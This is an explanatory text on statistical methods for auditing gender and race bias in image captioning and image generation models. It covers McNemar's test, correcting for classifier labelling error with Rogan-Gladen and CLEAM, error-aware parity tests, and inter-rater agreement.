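A refusal isn't always a failure. Six of the prompts asked about things a viewer could see, but four asked for guesses, such as "What kind of personality might this person have?" Declining to infer personality from a face is sensible. The refusal count includes such disclaimers, outright refusals and blank answers. The gaps reportedly appear for both kinds of prompt, but an auditor would want separate rates, because only refusals to describe what is visible clearly deny someone a useful description.

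### Matched images and McNemar's test

The ten Asian subjects and ten Black subjects appeared in different pictures, so a cluttered background or an unclear face could explain part of the gap. The COCO comparison has the same weakness. If the men in COCO are more often small figures in sports gear than the women are, captions of men will be harder to get right for reasons unrelated to gender.

In a paired test, the auditor creates two versions of each scene with the same pose, clothes and background, and changes only the person's apparent gender or race. Phillip Howard and colleagues used an image generator to make large sets of these matched images for *SocialCounterfactuals* (2024).

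In this invented example, an auditor has 40 pairs of pictures of people at work and counts a caption as correct if it names the right job.

| | Woman's picture correct | Woman's picture wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's picture correct | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| Man's picture wrong | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

The captions are correct for 85% of the men and 65% of the women. An ordinary test of independence would treat the 80 pictures as unrelated, but McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, accounts for the pairing.

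Discordant pairs are those with exactly one correct caption, the man's in b pairs and the woman's in c. The 25 pairs with two correct captions and the five with two wrong ones affect both groups' totals equally, so the gap in accuracy is (b − c)/n = (9 − 1)/40, or 20 percentage points.

If gender makes no difference, a discordant pair is equally likely to favour the man or the woman, like a coin toss. The probability that ten tosses split nine to one or more unevenly, in either direction, is 22/1,024, so p = 0.021. For larger counts, auditors can use the chi-squared approximation (b − c)²/(b + c), which has one degree of freedom. Here it gives 6.4 and p = 0.011, which is too low because there are only ten discordant pairs.

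The other 30 pairs affect the size of the gap but not the p-value. The same nine-to-one split among 400 pairs would give the same p-value but a gap of only two percentage points. An auditor should therefore report the number of pairs and the gap as well as the p-value. With five or fewer discordant pairs, the exact test can't be significant at the 5% level even if all of them favour the same group.

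### When pairing adds power

Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairs, gives p = 0.069 on the same captions. Pairing helps, as it did when several editors worked on the same portraits, because it removes the differences between easy and hard scenes. The benefit depends on how often the two captions in a pair are both correct or both wrong. Each result below has 34 correct captions for men and 26 for women.

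| Only the man's caption correct | Only the woman's caption correct | Same result for both | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 1 | 30 | 0.021 |
| 12 | 4 | 24 | 0.077 |
| 14 | 6 | 20 | 0.115 |

The third row is roughly what we would expect if the two captions in a pair were unrelated, so pairing has no advantage there. In the last row, success on one version tends to come with failure on the other, and the paired test gives a larger p-value than Fisher's test.

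Pairing can substantially reduce the number of pictures needed. If a quarter of all pairs are discordant and the true gap is 20 points, as in the second row, an auditor needs about 47 pairs, or 94 pictures, for 80% power under the usual approximation. With separate pictures and the same accuracy rates, the auditor would need about 73 per group, or 146 in all.

McNemar's test also suits the in-context learning study, because every model captioned the same photographs under different conditions. Idefics3 made 19 errors on women without examples and 27 with eight examples chosen by image similarity. If the 27 include all of the original 19, the discordant counts are 8 and 0 and p = 0.008. If the two sets of errors don't overlap, the counts are 27 and 19 and p is about 0.30. The published totals would be the same in either case, so anyone running a paired audit should publish the results for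 each image.

A paired test depends on the two versions of an image differing only in the demographic trait being tested. The portrait audits showed that image-editing tools often change skin tone or other features when the instructions don't call for it. If a tool also blurs a uniform when it turns a man into a woman, the captioning model may fail because of the blur. To limit this problem, an auditor can start half the pairs from a picture of a man and half from a picture of a woman, then ask people who haven't seen the captions to reject poor matches.

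### Crime words and other rare outcomes

Some of the most harmful captions are also the rarest, such as those that link an ordinary person to crime. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for such links in a collection of web images and captions that developers have used to train image models. They recovered about 376 million image-caption pairs, labelled the apparent gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in them, and searched the captions for 63 words related to crime.

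Men's share of the images with crime words was 57% higher than their share of the whole collection. By the same measure, people labelled Middle Eastern were overrepresented by 206% and those labelled Black by 51%, while those labelled White were underrepresented by 22%. Crime words were therefore about 1.9 times as common in captions of Black people as in those of White people (1.51 / 0.78), and about 3.9 times as common in captions of Middle Eastern people. Web users wrote these captions, so the figures describe training data, not a captioning model's output. A crime word may also refer to a victim, a police officer or someone else in the picture.

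Finding a similar disparity in a model's captions would require a very large sample. When Girrbach and colleagues had a model describe the people in the collection, its captions rarely included crime-related words. Suppose such words appear in 1 of 1,000 captions for one group and 2 of 1,000 for another. With 40 images of each group, there is about an 89% chance that none of the 80 captions contains one. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 23,500 images per group.

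Statistical power depends more on the number of captions containing a crime word than on the number of images. When the groups are the same size, each such caption is like a discordant pair, because it adds one to the count for one group or the other. Detecting a two-to-one ratio between the groups takes about 70 of these captions in total, which would require 47,000 images at these rates or about 4,600 at rates ten times higher.

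Searching for 63 words together raises the count, but the combined result can't show which words cause the disparity. Many single words are too rare to study even in 400 million captions. For a separate analysis of gender, the team started with 3,710 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and required each to appear at least 100 times, which removed more than 1,000. The team also tried to trace ethnic bias from the captions into trained models, but the result was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

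An audit can use fewer captions if it measures a more common but milder outcome, such as negative tone. After excluding captions that a word-scoring program rated neutral, the team found a negative tone in 33% of captions of men and 21% of captions of women. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 213 non-neutral captions per group.

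## Gender labels assigned by an imperfect classifier

People assigned the gender labels for the COCO photographs, but large audits of image generators usually rely on a classifier, a program that assigns each image to a category. Balestri used one to label 3,200 images from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. The paper reports no check of the classifier's accuracy, so readers must estimate how much labelling mistakes could have changed the results.

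### Two generators, four neutral prompts

Balestri tested the versions available on 28 January 2026 with the four neutral prompts, which include "someone" and "a human being". The face-analysis program DeepFace found a face in every image and estimated the person's gender, race and age.

To measure skin tone, the audit first adjusted each image's colours, because warm light can make the same skin look darker. It used the brightest part of the background as a stand-in for white. It then masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, found the dominant colours of the remaining skin, and matched them to the nearest step on three standard scales. The Monk scale has ten tones, with 10 the darkest. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, which dermatologists originally defined by how skin reacts to the sun.

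| Measure | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Range across the four prompts | 86.5% to 99.5% | 0.8% to 72.5% |
| Labelled as White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Labelled as Black | 0 images | 38 images |
| Average apparent age | 26.5 | 31.7 |
| Average Monk tone, by prompt | 4.2 to 5.1 | 3.4 to 3.9 |
| Fitzpatrick type I or II (the lightest) | 55% | 92% |

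DeepFace labelled none of Gemini's people as Black, yet their measured skin tones were darker than those of GPT Image's people. Balestri suggests that makeup partly explains this, since blush and contouring make skin measure as darker and Gemini drew mostly women. GPT Image's results don't clearly support that explanation. Its "someone" images showed mostly women and its "a human being" images almost only men, but their average Monk tones were nearly the same (3.42 and 3.50).

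The difference in gender is enormous, with a chi-squared statistic of 1,395 after Yates's correction. But the test treats every label as correct.

### How mistakes shift a measured share

Let p be the true share of women in a generator's output. Let s₁ be the share of women whom the classifier labels correctly, and s₀ the share of men whom it labels correctly. The images labelled as women consist of the women it got right and the men it got wrong:

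measured share = p·s₁ + (1 − p)(1 − s₀)

The next table uses invented accuracies.

| True share of women | Measured, if accuracy is 97% for women and 90% for men | Measured, if accuracy is 95% for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 31.8% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 53.5% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 95.0% |

When the classifier is equally accurate for women and men, its mistakes cancel out for a balanced generator and make a skewed one look less skewed. A difference in accuracy makes even a balanced generator look skewed. In the middle column, for example, it appears to draw 53.5% women.

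Suppose an auditor labels 1,600 images from this balanced generator and finds exactly 53.5% women. A goodness-of-fit test against equal shares gives

z = (0.535 − 0.5) / √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,600) = 2.8

which has a p-value of 0.005. About 80% of such audits would give a significant result, although the generator favours nobody. With 30 images, the same classifier would add about one woman to the expected 15. An exact test would then be significant in about 6% of audits, compared with 4% if every label were correct. The labelling error is just as large in the small audit, but random variation hides it.

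Classifier errors affect comparisons between generators less. If the classifier is equally accurate on both generators' images, two generators with the same true share will have the same measured share. A true difference is multiplied by s₁ + s₀ − 1, which is 0.87 in the example. Labelling mistakes can therefore hide a difference between generators but not create one. This no longer holds if one generator's style makes its women or men harder to recognise.

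### Undoing the error, and what it costs

Solving the equation for p gives

p = (measured share − (1 − s₀)) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

For the invented audit, this is (0.535 − 0.10) / 0.87, or exactly 50%. Other fields use the same formula. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, calls it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, calls it the adjusted count.

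Dividing the estimate by 0.87 to correct it also divides its random error by 0.87. The margin of error grows from 2.4 percentage points either way to 2.8 for 1,600 images, and from 18 points to 20.5 for 30 images. Because the number of images needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, the corrected estimate from 1,600 images is only as precise as one from about 1,217 perfectly labeled images, or about 76% (0.87²) as many.

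The loss of information is much greater when one group is rare. If only 5% of the people are women, the classifier in the example labels about 14% as women, and most of those are men. The corrected estimate then retains only about 29% of the information.

These margins treat the accuracies as known, but an auditor has to estimate them from hand-labelled images. If the 97% and 90% were estimated from images of 100 women and 100 men, the margin for the balanced generator would be about 4.8 points, and generating more images could never bring it below 3.9. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows this effect in job postings labelled by a language model. With the hand-checked sample fixed at 600 postings, the corrected interval stopped narrowing as the number of machine-labelled postings grew.

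Resampling can account for uncertainty in both the classifier's accuracies and the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated its classifier's two accuracies from 70 and 94 examples. In each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds, it drew new values for both accuracies and a new sample of the data.

### What labelling mistakes could explain

In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) measured DeepFace's accuracy on generated faces. They requested groups of people of one stated race and gender, such as three Black women, and used the request as the correct label. DeepFace's gender label matched the request for 92.7% of 1,832 faces.

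If that accuracy applied equally to women and men in Balestri's audit, the corrected share of women would be 26% for GPT Image and 101% for Gemini. Gemini's estimate exceeds 100% because DeepFace would have mistaken about 117 of 1,600 women for men, but it labelled only 101 of Gemini's people as men, so they could all have been women. The usual remedy is to cap the estimate at 100%, which would still leave the two generators about 74 percentage points apart.

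The audit's own results suggest that DeepFace did better than this. It labelled only three of GPT Image's 400 "human beings" as women, whereas a 7.3% error rate on men would have produced about 29. It labelled only two of Gemini's 400 "someone" images as men. Unless those images were unusually easy to classify, both error rates were probably below about 2%, and correcting for them would change GPT Image's 29.4% by only about one percentage point.

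Gupta and Brown also used DeepFace, and one of their smaller results is more vulnerable to labelling error. In ten occupations that they class as historically female, such as librarian and florist, DeepFace labelled 57.6% of 4,000 images as men. The p-value against equal shares is about 3 × 10⁻²². If half the faces in Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's test were women and every mistake was a woman labelled as a man, DeepFace mislabelled 14.6% of the women. At that rate, a balanced generator would appear to produce 57.3% men. This is a worst case, but it shows that a very small p-value doesn't rule out labelling error.

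Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace by hand. One of them reviewed 50 images and agreed with 48 of the labels, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval for accuracy of 86% to 99.5%. But only about 12 of the 50 would have shown women, too few to estimate how often DeepFace labels women as men, which is the error that matters most here. Their main finding, 76.4% men across all 8,000 images, is much less vulnerable to labeling errors. For a balanced generator to produce that result, DeepFace would have to mislabel more than half of all women, even if it labeled every man correctly.

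### CLEAM

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, NeurIPS 2023) brought this problem to the attention of researchers who study image generators. It proposed a correction called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement). The central formula of CLEAM is the one above, applied to the average measured share over several batches of images.

Testing it required generated images with trustworthy labels, so they paid online workers to label about 9,000 faces from each of two older face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and collected about 2,000 labelled images from Stable Diffusion. They then compared the share of women in the human labels with each classifier's estimate.

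| Generator and classifier | Accuracy, women and men | Women, human labels | Women, measured | Women, corrected | Relative error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, ResNet-18 | 94.7% and 98.3% | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 4.98% and 0.62% |
| StyleGAN2, VGG-16 | 80.1% and 91.9% | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% | 17.13% and 0.93% |
| Stable Diffusion ("an individual"), CLIP | 99.8% and 97.5% | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% | 9.14% and 0.05% |
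| Stable Diffusion ("a person"), CLIP | 99.8% and 97.5% | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% | 1.49% and 0.00% |

The errors in the last column are relative to the true share, so 9.14% means 1.7 percentage points out of 18.6. CLIP was right almost 99% of the time on average, but it made more mistakes on men, and most of the images for "an individual" showed men. StyleGAN2 looked almost gender-balanced when VGG-16 labeled its images.

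CLEAM's confidence intervals are less convincing than its corrected estimates because they treat the classifier's accuracies as exact. With another classifier, ResNet-34, the interval for StyleGAN2 runs from 62.8% to 63.8% and misses the true 64.2%. The Stable Diffusion intervals have the further problem that each uses 30 batches of 400 images from a labelled collection with only about 500 images per prompt, so the batches contain mostly the same pictures. The published margin for the prompt "an individual" is about half a percentage point, whereas 500 independent images would give about 3.4 points.

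Teo and colleagues also argue that some published improvements in fairness may be unreliable. One earlier method for reducing bias reported a relative improvement of 2.35%, smaller than the 4.98% measurement error in the table. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the same classifier labelled the images before and after the change, and much of its error would cancel out. When Teo and colleagues re-evaluated the method, the larger gender group's share fell from 72.7% to 68.0% without the correction and from 73.8% to 69.0% with it. The correction raised both shares by about one percentage point, so it barely changed the improvement.

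### A more lenient test

In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) change the test instead of correcting the estimate. They audited a set of 10,000 generated face images and a set of 1,500 celebrity photographs. People labelled the gender and skin type of every face, but each run of the audit used only some of these labels and relied on classifiers for the rest.

Their parity test compares a collection with a benchmark, such as equal numbers of women and men. If the classifier is 94% accurate, the test replaces a random 6% of the classifier's labels with labels drawn from the benchmark. With an equal benchmark, each new label is equally likely to be "woman" or "man". Human labels stay unchanged. The auditor repeats this many times and uses the median p-value. A related test checks whether an attribute such as skin type is equally common among women and men. It randomly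 swaps some of the predicted genders and replaces some of the predicted attributes with human labels.

The changes made the audits much more lenient. Lafargue and colleagues combined three ordinary statistical tests, including chi-squared, and recorded the overall verdict.

| Comparison | Number of verdicts | Effect of allowing for labelling errors |
|---|---|---|
| Collection against a benchmark | 135 | No difference found in 20 cases instead of 6 |
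| Women against men | 126 | 88 results changed, 84 of them towards leniency |

Some of the extra passes are hard to defend. The classifier labeled 26 of the 10,000 generated people as under three years old, while the world population benchmark implies about 200. The ordinary tests flagged this shortage, but the error-aware version did not.

The parity test always moves the measured share towards the benchmark, whatever mistakes the classifier makes. In the invented audit of 1,600 images, the average accuracy is 93.5%, so replacing 6.5% of the labels would shrink the 3.5-point gap to about 3.3 points. This would reduce z from 2.8 to 2.6, and the balanced generator would still fail. A generator that really drew 46% women would appear to draw exactly 50% and would pass both versions of the test. The formula for p gives the right answer in both cases if the two accuracies are known.

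A poor classifier also makes the parity test easier to pass, because the test replaces more of the classifier's labels. A company would therefore have a reason to choose a poor classifier, just as it has a reason to use few images in a significance test. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that their test of women against men tends to find no difference. They say they would rather encourage people to use the tool than catch every bias, since too many false alarms might put users off. That preference may be reasonable for a voluntary first check, but a test that tends to find no difference is a weak basis for certifying that a collection is fair.

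### Human raters and kappa

Auditors can also ask people to label the images. Lafargue and colleagues had three people label both collections and used the majority vote. The raters could hardly tell Fitzpatrick types III and IV apart, so the team merged the two types. Human labels contain mistakes too, and auditors usually report how often the raters agreed.

Simple percentages can be misleading because raters will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, allows for this:

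kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, two raters label two sets of 100 images.

| Set | Both say "woman" | Both say "man" | Disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
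|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Mostly men | 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 |

In the set with mostly men, both raters saw a woman in only five of the 15 images where at least one did. The 90% agreement comes almost entirely from images that both raters labeled as men. The overall agreement of more than 95% in Beldagli and colleagues' hospital audit could likewise hide disagreement about the few women among DALL-E 3's department heads.

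Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels. But none of these statistics measures accuracy. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön compared DeepFace with two other classifiers, CLIP and FairFace (trained on the photo collection of the same name). The three classifiers' gender labels had a very high alpha of 0.94. But DeepFace was 92.7% accurate, FairFace 99.7% and CLIP 99.9%, so DeepFace made at least 20 times as many mistakes as either of the others.

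The rate at which two raters agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. When they give different answers to a two-way question with one correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 10% of images, their average accuracy can't exceed 95%. It could be far lower, because raters who share a misconception, such as that long hair means a woman, will give the same wrong answers. A majority vote has the same weakness. If three raters are each 90% accurate, their majority vote is about 97% accurate when their mistakes are independent, but only 90% accurate when they all make the same mistakes.

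Mistakes that a classifier shares with human labelers also affect tests of its accuracy. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used AI to identify speakers at council meetings and had human labels with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72. It argues that the classifier's measured accuracy is a lower bound, because some of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the human labels. This holds if the classifier and the labelers make unrelated mistakes, but if both misread the same cases, the measured accuracy is too high.

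A gender label on a generated face can only record how viewers perceive the face, so the natural standard is the majority view of a large and varied group of people. Two or three raters with similar backgrounds may not agree with that majority.

### Real faces and generated ones

The correction requires knowing the classifier's accuracy on the audited images, but developers usually measure accuracy on photographs of real people. Gupta and Brown acknowledge that DeepFace, which was trained mostly on real photographs, may do worse on generated images. The evidence on this is mixed.

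| Classifier | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (Teo and colleagues) | Women 94.7%, men 98.3% | StyleGAN2: women 94.0%, men 98.4%; StyleSwin: women 95.7%, men 96.6% |
| CLIP (Teo and colleagues) | Women 99.8%, men 97.5% | Stable Diffusion: women 99–100%, men 97–98% |
| FairFace (Lafargue and colleagues) | 97.2% overall | 94.5% overall |

Teo and colleagues conclude that accuracy on real photographs is a good substitute for accuracy on generated images. But their tests of ResNet-18 favoured this conclusion, because the classifier and the two face generators had learned from the same collection of celebrity portraits. In Lafargue and colleagues' data, FairFace's error rate nearly doubled, from 2.8% on real photographs to 5.5% on generated images. If 5% of the people a generator drew were women, and FairFace had these error rates for both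 genders, the measured share of women would be 10%. Correcting it with the accuracy on real photographs would give 7.6%, which leaves about half of the error.

Accuracy can also vary among generated images. FairFace did very well on Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's faces, but their prompts named a gender, which may have produced more stereotypical faces that are easier to classify than those from prompts that say "someone". A classifier might recognise women less reliably in hard hats than in evening dress, and a single overall accuracy would then give the wrong correction for images of construction workers.

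The safest approach is to hand-label a sample of the audit's own images, but a simple random sample may contain too few of the rarer group. A random 100 of Gemini's 1,600 images would include only about six that DeepFace labelled as men. An auditor can instead sample separately from the images labelled as men and those labelled as women. Checking each sample by hand directly estimates how often each label is wrong, so the auditor doesn't need the formula for p.

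The sample has to include both kinds of label. In one dataset in *Who Is the Regression About?*, all the bias came from cases that the language model had failed to flag, so checking only the flagged cases would have missed it. For Gemini, an auditor could review all 101 images labelled as men and a random 200 of the 1,499 labelled as women. Suppose 80 of the 101 looked like men and none of the 200 did. The estimated share of men would be 80 in 1,600, or 5%. Finding no men in 200 images is still consistent with an error rate of up to 1.8%, or about 27 more men among the images labelled as women.
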